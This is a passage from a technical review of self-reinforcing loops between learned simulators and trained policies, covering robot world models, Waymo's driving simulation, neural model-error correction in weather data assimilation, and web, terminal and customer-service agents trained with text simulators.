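| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

One round with the simulator did about as well as two rounds without it, so the imagined attempts replaced roughly 250 real ones. After two rounds, the simulator's advantage was 11.6 percentage points, too large for chance in the test attempts to explain. The advantage was largest in drawing and scooping, where the policy without a simulator still failed often.

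The simulator probably helps because it lets the policy retry a failed attempt from the start. In one example, the real arm fails to grasp the scoop, but some of the imagined attempts from the same opening image succeed, which gives the policy successes to copy where it previously had only a failure. On the drawing task, the success rate fell when the team halved the number of imagined attempts, and also when they left out the real successes.

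This works only if the reward network that filters the imagined attempts can detect failures. In a sample of 40 human-labelled attempts, the network accepted 8 of the 18 failures when the team used its plain yes-or-no answer. The team therefore accepted an attempt only if the network gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced false acceptances. They tuned the network only on recordings from the first round, although the policy and the simulator kept changing.

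Training on the policy's own attempts reduced the number of real failures that the simulator showed as successes from 11 in 20 to 1 in 20, but the paper doesn't say whether the test clips were excluded from the training data. It also doesn't compare the updated simulator with one that stayed fixed for both rounds, so the 11.6 points measure the value of having a simulator but don't show whether updating it helped.

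### A reproduction that failed

Chen and colleagues, who tested six robot simulators on unusual actions, tried to reproduce VLAW in RoboTwin, a set of two-armed robot tasks in a physics engine. They used VLAW's simulator, Ctrl-World, with a different policy network, and updated both every round. On a task that involves rotating a QR code, the success rate over 100 episodes fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two.

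The loop-gain formula gives a rough comparison if we use the policy's failure rate in place of the error. VLAW's failure rates of 54%, 25.6% and 13.2% imply a gain of about 0.4, while the reproduction's 41%, 54% and 86% imply a gain of about 2.5. Neither figure is precise. With 100 episodes per measurement, the first rise in the reproduction's failure rate could have been anything from nothing to 27 points, but the overall rise from 41% to 86% is far too large to be chance.

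Chen and colleagues found two faults in the imagined attempts. Some showed no progress, or showed false progress because the video was distorted, for instance when a gripper disappeared. Others looked plausible but did not follow the commanded action. In one task, the robot had to empty a cup into a bin. The policy's movements failed to pick up the cup in the physics engine, but Ctrl-World, given the same movements, showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring.

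Because the policy learns by imitation, each false success trains it to repeat movements that fail. The simulator receives recordings of the resulting failures in the next round, but in this experiment they evidently did not correct it fast enough. The cup example comes from a different task than the collapse, so it suggests a cause but does not prove it. Changing the policy network or the visual setting may also have contributed.

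The team then changed the procedure and tested it on the bin task. Each round now used 30 attempts in the physics engine and 3,000 imagined ones, and the imagined attempts had to pass two filters. The first was a reward network that scored progress on the task. The second used another network to estimate the gripper's pose in the generated video, and compared the estimated rotation with the rotation the policy commanded. The team also drew a third of the policy's training data from expert demonstrations.

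They ran this procedure with Ctrl-World, which was trained on expert demonstrations, and with their own simulator, WorldSync, whose training data include many actions an expert would not take. An auxiliary network must predict the gripper's movement from WorldSync's internal features, which forces those features to represent the action. WorldSync also trains on pairs of recordings that start from the same state but use different actions, and learns to reproduce the difference between their outcomes.

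After two rounds, success on the bin task rose from 52% to 57% with Ctrl-World and to 65% with WorldSync. The team also ran one or two rounds on real robots, with 25 tests per result.

| Real-robot task | Start | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups (two rounds) | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
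| Putting pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Chance could explain the gap between the two simulators on any one of these tasks. Over all four, however, the robots succeeded in 78 of 100 tests with WorldSync and 61 with Ctrl-World, compared with 59 at the start. The revised procedure therefore avoided a collapse with the expert-trained Ctrl-World but produced almost no average gain. The simulators differ in several ways, so these results don't show which change mattered most. In a separate test of how well WorldSync follows actions, the wider range of actions cut the error in the gripper's path by 35%, and the two extra training objectives cut the remaining error by about a third.

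The filters discarded more than 80% of the imagined attempts in every round. But they would be poor at detecting drift, because the action check divides each attempt's rotation error by the median error of its batch. If every attempt's rotation error doubled, this part of the score would stay the same.

### A frozen simulator against an updated one

More accurate simulators generally train better policies. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared three versions of a simulator on one group of LIBERO tasks. Training in the least accurate version raised success by 0.8 points, while the other two raised it by 13.8 and 33.4. But a developer deciding whether to run an update loop needs to know what happens when the simulator changes during policy training.

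*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a real two-armed robot. The robot pulled wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it, tossed a ball into a bucket, and played tabletop curling against a person.

The method rewinds the simulator to a point partway through a recorded attempt and has the policy generate different movements from there. The simulator plays each one through to the end several times, and a reward network evaluates the results. Suppose one movement succeeds in six of eight continuations and another in two of eight. The better movement gets the top label, 5, and the other gets a 2 because its success rate is a third as high. The policy trains with these labels as an extra input and acts with the label set to 5.

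The robot, the search and both kinds of training run at the same time. Each search uses the same versions of the policy and simulator throughout, so that it compares movements under the same conditions. Only real trajectories update the simulator, which protects it from the collapse that synthetic training data can cause. Each simulator update trains a small set of added weights for 400 steps, then takes another 100 steps to restore fast video generation.

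For the comparison, the team switched off these updates after the simulator's initial training.

| Measure | Frozen simulator | Updated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ball tossing, success | 26.67% | 40.00% |
| Block extraction, success | 64.67% | 69.33% |
| Block extraction, push hits the right block | 78.67% | 89.33% |
| Blocks extracted in a row | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Growth of image error along a curling rollout | 1.90 times | 1.38 times |

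The ball-tossing policy started with a 25.56% success rate and hardly improved with a frozen simulator, succeeding on 24 of 90 throws. With an updated simulator, it succeeded on 36 of 90, which beat the 31.48% average of three people throwing by hand. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two versions about 6% of the time. The gap in block extraction, 104 successes against 97 out of 150, could easily be chance, although the improvement in hitting the right block is clearer. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which would add to the uncertainty.

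How movements were labelled also mattered. When the team kept updating the simulator but labelled each movement by a single outcome instead of its success rate over many continuations, block extraction fell to 59.33%, lower than with the frozen simulator.

Luo and colleagues measured image error by replaying the recorded actions of 64 curling episodes in both simulators and comparing the resulting videos with the recordings. Between the first and last quarter of a rollout, the average pixel error rose from 12.5 to 23.7 in the frozen simulator and from 10.5 to 14.5 in the updated one. In one episode, the frozen simulator moved a stone that had already stopped at the centre of the target, and brought a second stone into the target while the real one was still sliding. Such errors change the score of an imagined shot, and therefore the label the policy trains on.

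However, the updated simulator, unlike the frozen one, had trained on those 64 episodes. The test shows that it learned the new recordings, but not how well it predicts new shots by the same policy. Testing on episodes held out of each update would have measured that. The success rates don't have this problem because they come from new attempts on the real robot.

The team also checked whether the reward network mistakes failures for successes. It made no such mistake in 40 imagined replays of failed block extractions. The replays came from only eight real episodes, so the result is still compatible with a false-success rate as high as 30%.

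### Other ways to build the loop

VLAW and Rollback both use a separate network to judge success. In World-VLA-Loop, the simulator predicts both the video and a success-or-failure reward from the same internal representation (Wang et al.). This removes the need for a separate network, but it probably makes false successes harder to catch. If the representation wrongly places a cup in the gripper, the video and the reward may both indicate that the grasp succeeded.

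RISE uses one model to predict the next images and another to estimate how much progress they show towards the goal. The policy can therefore learn from short imagined sequences instead of simulations of the whole task. The shorter sequences limit rollout error, but the method depends on learned progress estimates, which are harder to get right than a judgment of whether a finished attempt succeeded. The predictive model stays fixed while the policy trains.

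Luo and colleagues rebuilt RISE on the simulator that Rollback uses. In ball tossing, RISE's score fell from 25.56% to 24.44% after two hours and ended at 28.89% after eight. Rollback did much better with an updated simulator, but scored 26.67% with a frozen one. Rollback's search therefore showed no advantage over RISE on this task without the updates.

A simulator can also be useful before anyone updates it. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a video simulator that had already been trained on a large collection of robot recordings. On a real robot, the policy averaged 67.5% success across two drawer tasks and two tasks with a toy-kitchen eggplant. A policy trained in a conventional physics engine averaged 45%, even though the engine contained copies of the test scenes.

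*World-Gymnast* also tests something close to VLAW's policy step, training the policy to imitate imagined successes selected by a vision-language model. The resulting policy averaged about 29%, almost the same as the original. Unlike VLAW, this version used no new real attempts and did not retrain the simulator first, which may explain why it added so little. *World-Gymnast* also describes a loop in the style of Sutton's Dyna, in which the simulator is retrained on the new policy's real attempts before the next round.

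### Four loops and the attribution problem

Wang and colleagues distinguish four loops through which a simulator's predictions can change a system. A single robot often runs several at once.

| Loop | What it feeds back | How it can reinforce its own errors | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | New or generated recordings | Coverage narrows to what the simulator already shows well | Ability on unseen cases per unit of real interaction, against uniform data collection |
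| Reward | Scores for real or imagined outcomes | The policy satisfies the score instead of the task | Agreement between predicted and real outcomes for the policy's own actions |
| Policy | Imagined attempts for training or planning | Behaviour improves in the simulator and worsens in reality | Real performance with equal data and computing power |
| Simulator | Measured prediction errors | The simulator forgets rare events and absorbs the policy's bias | Gains on the known fault and losses on a fixed audit set |

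VLAW runs all four, at least in its first round. The failed reproduction is an example of what can go wrong in the policy loop. It is harder to tell whether the simulator loop is working, because the policy changes at the same time. A simulator can seem to improve just because the policy has learned to avoid situations the simulator predicts badly, so Wang and colleagues call for controlled comparisons.

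Suppose a simulator gets 5% of front grasps and 40% of side grasps wrong. The old policy grasps from the side half the time, and the new policy only 10% of the time. Retraining changes the simulator's error rates to 4% for front grasps and 50% for side grasps.

| | Error on the old policy's attempts | Error on the new policy's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Old simulator | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| New simulator | 27.0% | 8.6% |

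The new simulator is no more accurate than the old one on the new policy's attempts, and it is less accurate on the old policy's attempts. A developer who tests each simulator only on the attempts of the policy in use at the time will miss this, because the error falls from 22.5% to 8.6% and the update appears to have worked. That drop comes entirely from the change in policy. Detecting the problem requires testing both simulators on both sets of attempts.

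Conversely, a policy may seem to improve because a simulator update has introduced an error that makes its actions look successful. VLAW and Rollback rule this out by reporting success rates from real-world tests. They also compare their simulators on identical recordings, so a change of policy can't explain the differences in simulator accuracy. Rollback also runs the whole loop with and without simulator updates, which shows the updates' combined effect on the policy. But both projects' main tests cover only the training tasks, so they can't show whether the simulator has become worse at other things.

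The tested loops are also short. VLAW and its reproduction each ran for two rounds, and Rollback ran for eight hours with one robot. The reproduction shows that two rounds can be enough to expose a bad loop, but they can't confirm that a loop is good, because a gain of 1.1 looks almost the same as a gain of 0.9 after two rounds. Rollback's success rate in ball tossing was still rising when the run ended, from 33.33% after six hours to 40.00% after eight, so its eventual level is unknown. Wang and colleagues propose tests that run several cycles and measure gains, losses and variety after each one, using events and failures kept out of the system's training.

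### Driver, simulator and critic

Driving companies have far more data than any robotics laboratory but publish fewer measurements. Waymo builds three systems around one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates situations for training and testing, and the Critic evaluates the driving and finds its weaknesses.

Waymo (2026) explains in a later post that replaying recorded drives isn't enough, because the recorded cars carry on as they did on the day even if the Driver brakes. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react, so the Driver can learn from the consequences of its own choices through reinforcement learning. This is a policy loop in Wang and colleagues' terms, and the Critic adds a reward loop, but Waymo describes no simulator loop.

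Because the Driver, Simulator and Critic share an underlying model, one improvement can benefit all three, but they may also make the same errors. If the model wrongly predicts how cyclists behave in snow, the Simulator may generate unrealistic cyclists and the Critic may rate the way the Driver passes them as acceptable. Recordings from real roads can reveal such an error if the cars encounter enough cyclists in snow.

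There is little public evidence on how accurate these simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired tests of how its software drives in simulation and on real roads. Other companies don't publish similar measurements, although Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism so far. Even a high average can hide large errors in rare events, which are a main reason for simulating driving. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report rare events separately.

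## Weather models corrected by each day's observations

Weather forecasters run a similar loop, but they have frequent independent measurements, which robot laboratories and hospitals mostly lack. Ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure the real atmosphere several times a day. Forecasts don't affect the weather, so these measurements also avoid the problem of hospital records, which reflect the treatment that a prediction prompted.

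### Combining a forecast with measurements

Instruments never cover the whole atmosphere at once, so a forecast centre estimates the atmosphere's current state by combining its latest forecast with new observations. Forecasters call this data assimilation and the estimate an analysis. The centre starts its next forecast from the analysis, then combines that forecast with the next observations. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) explains that the forecast model thus carries information from past observations into later analyses.

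Suppose the forecast for one place is 20 degrees, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 23. Let B and R be the squares of these errors, 4 and 1. The best weight for the observation is

K = B/(B + R) = 4/5,

so the analysis is 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4 degrees. Its typical error is √((1 − K)B), or about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than that of either source.

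R comes from knowledge of the instrument, but B is harder to estimate because nobody knows the forecast's error in advance. Many centres therefore run an ensemble of slightly different forecasts and use their spread to estimate it. The ensemble also shows which errors are correlated. If the forecasts that are warmer at one place are also warmer 100 kilometres away, a single thermometer can correct both. Corrections at places without instruments depend on these correlations.

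### Filter divergence and inflation

If the assumed forecast error is too small, observations get too little weight. Suppose the real temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per cycle, but the forecast model keeps it constant and the assimilation system treats the model as perfect. The analysis is then the plain average of all the thermometer readings so far, so the k-th reading gets a weight of 1/k when it arrives, which is 1% at the 100th cycle. By then, the system's estimate of its own error is 0.1 degrees, but the analysis is 5 degrees too cold and falling further behind. Specialists call this filter divergence.

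The usual remedy is inflation, which increases the assumed forecast error before each analysis. If the system multiplies B by a factor λ every cycle, the weight on new observations settles at 1 − 1/λ instead of falling to zero.

| Inflation factor λ | Weight on each new reading | Assumed error | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 100 cycles | 1% and falling | 0.10° | 5.0° and growing |
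| 1.05 | 5% | 0.22° | 2.0° |
| 1.4 | 29% | 0.53° | 0.48° |
| 4 | 75% | 0.87° | 0.78° |

Too much inflation makes the analysis follow the thermometer's noise. At a factor of 1.4, the actual error is close to both its minimum and the assumed error.

If the observations have weight K in the correction, a fraction 1 − K of the inherited error remains after it. If the forecast also multiplies existing errors by a stretch factor L, each full cycle multiplies the error by L(1 − K), which is the loop gain. The error shrinks when the loop gain is below 1, so with L = 1.2, K must be greater than one sixth.

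Real ensembles usually have too little spread. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) gives two likely causes: the standard update underestimates the error that remains after an analysis, and the forecasts don't account for flaws in the model. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) adds that ensembles often have too few members. The system in that paper, like many others, also rejects observations that differ too much from the forecast. This rule guards against broken instruments, but if the forecast has already diverged from the real weather, the rule could discard the observations that would correct it.

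### Training a neural correction inside the cycle

Inflation allows for errors in the forecast model but doesn't remove them. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting organisation, and their collaborators are training a neural network to correct these errors. The network F, with weights p, adds a correction to each step of the physical model M:

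x(t+1) = M(x(t)) + F(p, x(t)).

They train it inside ECMWF's assimilation method, 4D-Var, which looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations in a window of time, typically 12 hours. The neural version adjusts the network's weights as well. Written for single numbers, it minimises

J(x₀, p) = (x₀ − x_b)²/2B + (p − p_b)²/2P + Σ (y_k − H(x_k))²/2R.

The first term penalises moving the starting state x₀ away from the previous forecast x_b. The second penalises changing the weights p from their previous values p_b. The sum penalises differences between each observation y_k and the corrected model's prediction for that moment. H converts the model's state x_k into what the instrument would record, such as the microwave radiation reaching a satellite. B, P and R, which are large matrices in the real system, set how strong each penalty is. After each window, the new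 weights become p_b for the next.

Farchi, Chrust and colleagues first tried this version of the method on a simplified two-layer model of the atmosphere, in *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022). A network that kept learning as observations arrived corrected the model better than one trained only on stored data.

*Online model error correction with neural networks* (Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to ECMWF's full physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System. The network has about 1.2 million weights and processes one vertical column of air at a time. It corrects temperature, surface pressure and two quantities that describe the wind. The team first trained it on stored analyses to predict the corrections that assimilation had made to past forecasts, then continued training it within the assimilation cycle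 during the summer of 2022. The continued training reduced temperature errors in parts of the stratosphere by up to 30% compared with freezing the pre-trained network.

The team also compared the forecasts with independent observations. Temperature and wind forecasts were more accurate throughout the depth of the atmosphere than those made with ECMWF's standard method of handling model error. A comparison with ECMWF's own analyses had not made this improvement evident. But the network was still learning during the test period, so the results didn't show whether its corrections would work in another year.

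### Learning in order and learning at random

Farchi, Chrust and colleagues tested this directly in *Batched NN 4D-Var* (October 2026). They trained networks on observations from 2024, saved frozen copies during training, and used those copies in 183 ten-day forecasts spread over 2025. All the networks had the same pre-training on stored analyses, which by itself reduced forecast errors in 2025 by up to about 4%. That benefit peaked a day or two into the forecasts and then faded.

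In three experiments, the network learned from windows in chronological order for ten months. The first adjusted the starting state and the network together, as in the equation above. The other two fixed the starting state at ECMWF's existing analysis and adjusted only the network. Two more experiments also adjusted only the network, but took the windows in random order.

| What the training adjusts | Window | Order | Forecasts during training, 2024 | Forecasts with frozen networks, 2025 |
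|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and network | 12 hours | Chronological | Mixed | Worse as training continued |
| Network only | 12 hours | Chronological | Mixed | Worse as training continued |
| Network only | 48 hours | Chronological | Errors over 10% lower in some cases | Worse as training continued |
| Network only, one window per update | 48 hours | Random | Not tested | Better, but with noisy progress |
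| Network only, eight windows per update | 48 hours | Random | Not tested | Clearly better as training continued |

The reduction of more than 10% was in forecast errors for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, up to three days ahead. A real forecaster would not get all of this gain. Each forecast started three hours into its 48-hour window, so the network had already trained on observations from most of the first two days of the forecast.

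Chronological learning probably failed because a weather model's errors change with the season and the type of weather. After ten months, the latest updates all come from autumn, and they can overwrite what the network learned in spring. Making P smaller helps preserve what the network learned earlier, but it also slows all learning. With a random order, successive updates come from different seasons.

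The most successful version processes N = 8 windows separately and averages the changes they suggest:

p_new = p_b + (1/N) Σ δp_i,

where δp_i is the change that window i would make on its own. If the random parts of these changes are independent, averaging eight of them cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8. This version also went through the year's data eight times in the same number of updates. The single-window version went through it only once and did no averaging, yet it still tended to improve, especially for temperature. It used the same window length and the same cost function as the failed 48-hour experiment, so the order of the windows seems to matter in itself.

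A forecast model can also lower its average error by blurring the weather, because a blurred storm in roughly the right place scores better than a sharp one in the wrong place. Farchi and colleagues checked for this by measuring the energy of the winds at the height where about half the atmosphere's mass lies below. The energy was practically the same with and without the correction, so blurring doesn't explain the improvement.

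Random order works only if the starting states already exist, but in an ordinary cycle each window's starting state depends on the window before. The successful method therefore stores a year of analyses and observations and retrains the network on them afterwards, instead of changing it after each day's weather. The delay matters less because the physical model's errors change mainly when ECMWF upgrades the model. The team expects that after an upgrade, a network could start from its old weights and need only some fine-tuning.

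This work is still at the research stage. The experiments used a coarser version of the model than ECMWF's daily forecasts do, and the team considers the correction a possible candidate for operational use once it performs better, especially in the tropics.

### Errors in the starting state or in the model?

A forecast can be wrong because it started from the wrong state or because the model advanced that state incorrectly. Suppose an observation one step ahead is 3 degrees warmer than the forecast. If the assumed error variances for the starting temperature (B), the network's correction (P) and the thermometer (R) are all 1, the cost function is lowest when the starting temperature and the network's correction each rise by 1 degree and the remaining degree is treated as thermometer error. If P is 4 instead, the network's correction rises by 2 degrees and the other two shares fall to half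 a degree each. If the error was entirely in the starting temperature, the network has now learned to add 2 degrees that later forecasts don't need.

Good values of P are hard to choose because nobody has direct measurements of the errors in a network's weights. Farchi and colleagues therefore fixed the starting state in most of their experiments. This prevents changes to the state from compensating for the model's errors, but the network can still learn any errors left in the analysis. Averaging over many windows should cancel the errors that vary from day to day, but not those that recur.

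A good fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast, one of the AI models from the two-year test, and fitted its ten-day forecasts from 36 past dates to what had happened. Changing only the starting state reduced the forecast loss by 79%, changing only the model by 76%, and changing both by 80%.

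They then checked each change to the starting state with a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted it only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, they adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. Without this check, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 79% but Pangu-Weather's by only 14%, so much of the change was probably compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. With the check, the reductions were 31% and 21%, and adding the changes to GraphCast's weights brought its total reduction to 75%.

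The separation is only partial, because the check misses errors that both models share. Without the matching starting states, the new weights improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7% on the first day but worsened them by 9% on the fifth. The weights may be fitted to particular weather situations and be of little use for identifying GraphCast's general errors.

The correction made forecasts worse in the tropics, so Farchi and colleagues switched it off between 30 degrees south and 30 degrees north, which is half of the Earth's surface. Even then, most of the remaining damage to forecasts was in that region. They don't know the cause, but they suggest that the network may need information about humidity, which it neither receives nor corrects. It may also need to update its correction every hour instead of every three, or to use data from neighbouring columns of air, because tropical storms are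 organised over wide areas. The 2024 study had found improvements in the tropics when it compared forecasts with observations, but those forecasts came from the season in which the network was learning.

### AI models trained on another model's analyses

ECMWF produced ERA5, the weather record on which most AI weather models train, by using data assimilation to combine observations with forecasts from an older version of its physical model. Farchi and colleagues point out that ERA5 therefore contains some of that model's biases. Observations correct most of these biases where they are plentiful, but where there are none, the weight given to observations, K, is effectively zero and the analysis is the physical model's forecast. An AI model that trains on data from such regions is learning from synthetic data, even though the dataset as a whole is based on real measurements.

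The analyses also change over time. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) compares ERA5, which has a resolution of about 31 kilometres, with ECMWF's current operational analyses, which have a resolution of about 9 kilometres and come from a much newer version of the model. ERA5 takes sea temperatures and sea ice from outside sources, while the newer system updates them along with the atmosphere. An AI model trained on one set of analyses and started from the other can therefore receive inputs unlike its training data.

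ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, became operational in February 2025 and starts every forecast from the physical system's analysis. Developers first train it on ERA5 and then fine-tune it on operational analyses. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeating the fine-tuning regularly, because each new version of the physical system shifts the data even if the atmosphere has not changed. Schloer and colleagues built two versions of a model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. They trained one on ERA5 alone and fine-tuned the other on a mixture of ERA5 and operational analyses from several versions of the physical system, so that it would depend less on any single version of that system.

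Forecasts cannot all start from ERA5, because even its preliminary release runs about five days behind. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, measured the effect of the mismatch in five AI models. Forecasts that started from the analyses of the US Global Forecast System generally had larger errors than those that started from ERA5. However, the team also scored the forecasts against ERA5, which favours those that start from it.

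Their remedy leaves the AI model unchanged and adjusts the starting state until the model's short forecast agrees with real observations. This recovered much of the lost accuracy for the first few days. It used observations from up to six hours after the forecast began, so a centre using it the same way would have to issue its forecasts later.

### Learned models inside the cycle

In these examples, a physical model still produces the analysis. Replacing it with a learned model is harder. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) ran ensembles of 80 forecasts and corrected them every six hours using only real measurements of surface pressure. A physical model can reconstruct much of the atmosphere from these measurements, but all three purely learned models they tested, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, became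 unstable within four weeks.

In GraphCast, each correction added small-scale noise that built up over the cycles. Filtering the noise out of the corrections kept the system running, but its errors in the middle of the atmosphere were nearly three times those of the physical model and were still growing after 60 days. GraphCast's forecasts matched the surface-pressure observations about as well as the physical model's did throughout, so a check on only the surface-pressure prediction residuals would have missed the failure. The links between surface pressure and the air above had become too weak in GraphCast's ensemble, so the observations were correcting only the surface.

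A wider range of observations and a suitable form of inflation help keep the system stable. Takeshima and colleagues kept a purely learned system stable for two years with real measurements of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, although on a very coarse grid. Each analysis shrinks the differences between the ensemble's members, and inflation has to restore them. When the team enlarged the shrunken differences, errors rose sharply at times. The system was stable when each member instead combined 90% of its difference from before the analysis with 10% of its difference from after it.

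The likely reason is that assimilation introduces small physical inconsistencies, such as winds that don't match the pressure pattern. Physical models tend to remove these within the next forecast, but learned models are worse at this. Enlarging the differences also enlarges the inconsistencies, whereas blending dilutes them. Even in the stable system, errors tended to be larger where there were fewer observations.

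In November 2026, Toedtli and colleagues reported success with a system that combined a physical model with GraphCast. The physical model produced the best estimate of the atmosphere, while GraphCast produced only the 20 ensemble forecasts that determine how much weight observations get and how far their influence spreads. After every analysis, the system shifted the ensemble so that its average matched the physical model's estimate. Over a month of real observations, including satellite data, the combined system was at least as accurate as a purely physical one at most heights and needed no extra inflation. It did worse near the top of GraphCast's range, where the system had to extrapolate.

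Lehmann and colleagues had found that noise grows exponentially in GraphCast when the model runs freely, and Slivinski and colleagues had seen the model fail within weeks even with regular corrections. The shift after every analysis probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Toedtli and colleagues, because it stops errors in GraphCast's average forecast from carrying over to the next cycle. But Toedtli and colleagues also used far more kinds of observation and a coarser version of GraphCast, and didn't test how much each change contributed.

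## Language-model agents and the text simulators they train in

Agents that use software get reliable feedback. When an agent clicks a link or runs a command, the software returns the true result as text. A language model can learn to simulate the software by predicting that text.

For websites, the text is usually an accessibility tree, an outline of the page that lists its visible links, buttons and text boxes, each with a number. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking item 4, and the simulator uses that action and the current outline to write the outline of the next page. The same approach works for a terminal, where the simulator predicts a command's output, and for people, where a language model plays a customer and writes the next message.

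Language models start with an advantage over a robot's video model because they were trained on a great deal of text about software. In an example from *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the simulator correctly listed the options in GitHub's sorting menu, although its fine-tuning data had no examples of anyone opening that menu. However, it invented the search results, so an agent asked for the most popular project would have named the wrong one.

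*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that agents need simulators even where real actions are quick, to keep agents in training away from live accounts. Other developers avoid using live accounts without relying on a learned simulator. For example, *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real software on virtual machines and can run more than 2,000 of these machines at once.

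### Retraining a web agent and its simulator together

Fang and colleagues used the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the starting point for both the agent and the simulator, and also to judge success during training. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts tasks from a set of 1,516 on real websites.
2. The judge picks out the successful attempts, and the agent trains on them.
3. The simulator trains on the same attempts, learning to predict each real page from the previous page and action.
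4. The new agent tries the tasks again, and both models retrain.
5. The agent practises the tasks it has failed in the simulator, starting from a real page and continuing for up to seven steps. The final agent trains on the simulated successes together with real ones.

The table gives success rates on two sets of test tasks on real websites.

| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
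|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Real attempts only, one round | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| Real attempts only, two rounds | 38.2% | 17.0% |
| Real attempts only, three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Real and simulated attempts | 42.5% | 22.6% |
| The same, planning one step ahead | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| The same, planning two steps ahead | 51.4% | 24.5% |

With real attempts alone, progress on WebVoyager stopped after one round. Simulated attempts added about four points there, which could be due to chance. Planning helped more. Before each move, the agent proposes up to three actions, the simulator predicts what would follow from each, and GPT-4o, an outside model, scores the results. The gain from planning therefore isn't due to the simulator alone, but when GPT-4o also made the predictions, success on WebVoyager was only 44.6%.

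Fang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the simulated pages against the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Steps into the simulation | Simulator after one round | Simulator after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 46.6 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| 4 or more | 37.7 | 45.3 |

The second round greatly improved the first predicted page but did not improve the third. In a seven-step practice attempt, most pages therefore come from the range where the simulator scores below 50. Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm, because the agent is learning how to act rather than what the pages say. That is plausible for skills such as finding a search box. But the judge also reads the invented pages, and because it shares its origins with the simulator, it may accept the simulator's false successes.

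The simulator always trains on real pages, which protects it from model collapse. But its mistakes can still affect its later training data by changing the agent's behavior, as in VLAW's robot loop.

### Keeping only the correct predictions

Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, close off that route. Their simulator also trains on real observations, but the agent never trains on a wrong prediction. They use the simulator only to save time. Their agent solves tasks in a terminal and spends nearly half its time waiting for commands to finish. At each step:

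1. The terminal starts running the agent's command while a small simulator predicts the output.
2. The agent begins working out its next command from the prediction.
3. When the real output arrives, the system compares the two. If they match exactly, the agent carries on. If not, the system discards the work based on the prediction, and the agent starts again from the real output.

The simulator has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 or 32 billion for the agent. In 47,762 attempts with the smaller agent, 66.4% of predictions matched exactly, 30.5% were wrong, and in the remaining 3.1% the command finished before the prediction. A prediction took 0.1 seconds on average and a command 1.7 seconds. Some outputs are easy to predict, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, but predictions for the command that prints the date almost never matched. The method cut running time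 by 9.3% for the smaller agent and 14.2% for the larger one.

A wrong prediction wastes computing time but doesn't affect what the agent learns. The agent can't exploit the simulator's mistakes, and those mistakes can't influence the next round of data. But every command still has to run for real, so this method can't replace risky or expensive actions as WebEvolver's can.

The design also makes it easier to isolate the effect of updating the simulator than in the robot loops, because the simulator doesn't change what the agent learns. Montgomery and colleagues saved the agent's attempts during training and used them to train one simulator throughout and another only up to step 100, so both faced the same agent. The frozen simulator's match rate was 4.8 percentage points below the updated one's at step 200 and 9.1 points below at step 500. The terminal didn't change, so the growing gap came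 from the agent's changing behavior.

### A customer-service agent that learns from its mistakes

A terminal returns one true output for each command, but there is no comparable check on whether an agent handled a complaint properly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that has to work without one. The agent handles customer service for Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business, in seven regions. The company wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, which it first trained on logs from the existing service. The new model then took over part of the live traffic, and in each of five update rounds it trained on its own mistakes.

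CARE retrains the agent but not the simulator, which the team uses mainly to test new versions of the agent. In this simulator, ordinary software tracks orders and refunds by fixed rules, and a language model plays the customer. A refund counts only if the agent requested it through the proper tool and the software carried it out, whatever the agent tells the customer. The simulated customer knows only what a real one could see. For example, if the software lists an order as delivered, the customer can't dispute the delivery until the agent mentions it or the status appears on screen.

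For real conversations, the system establishes mistakes in stages:

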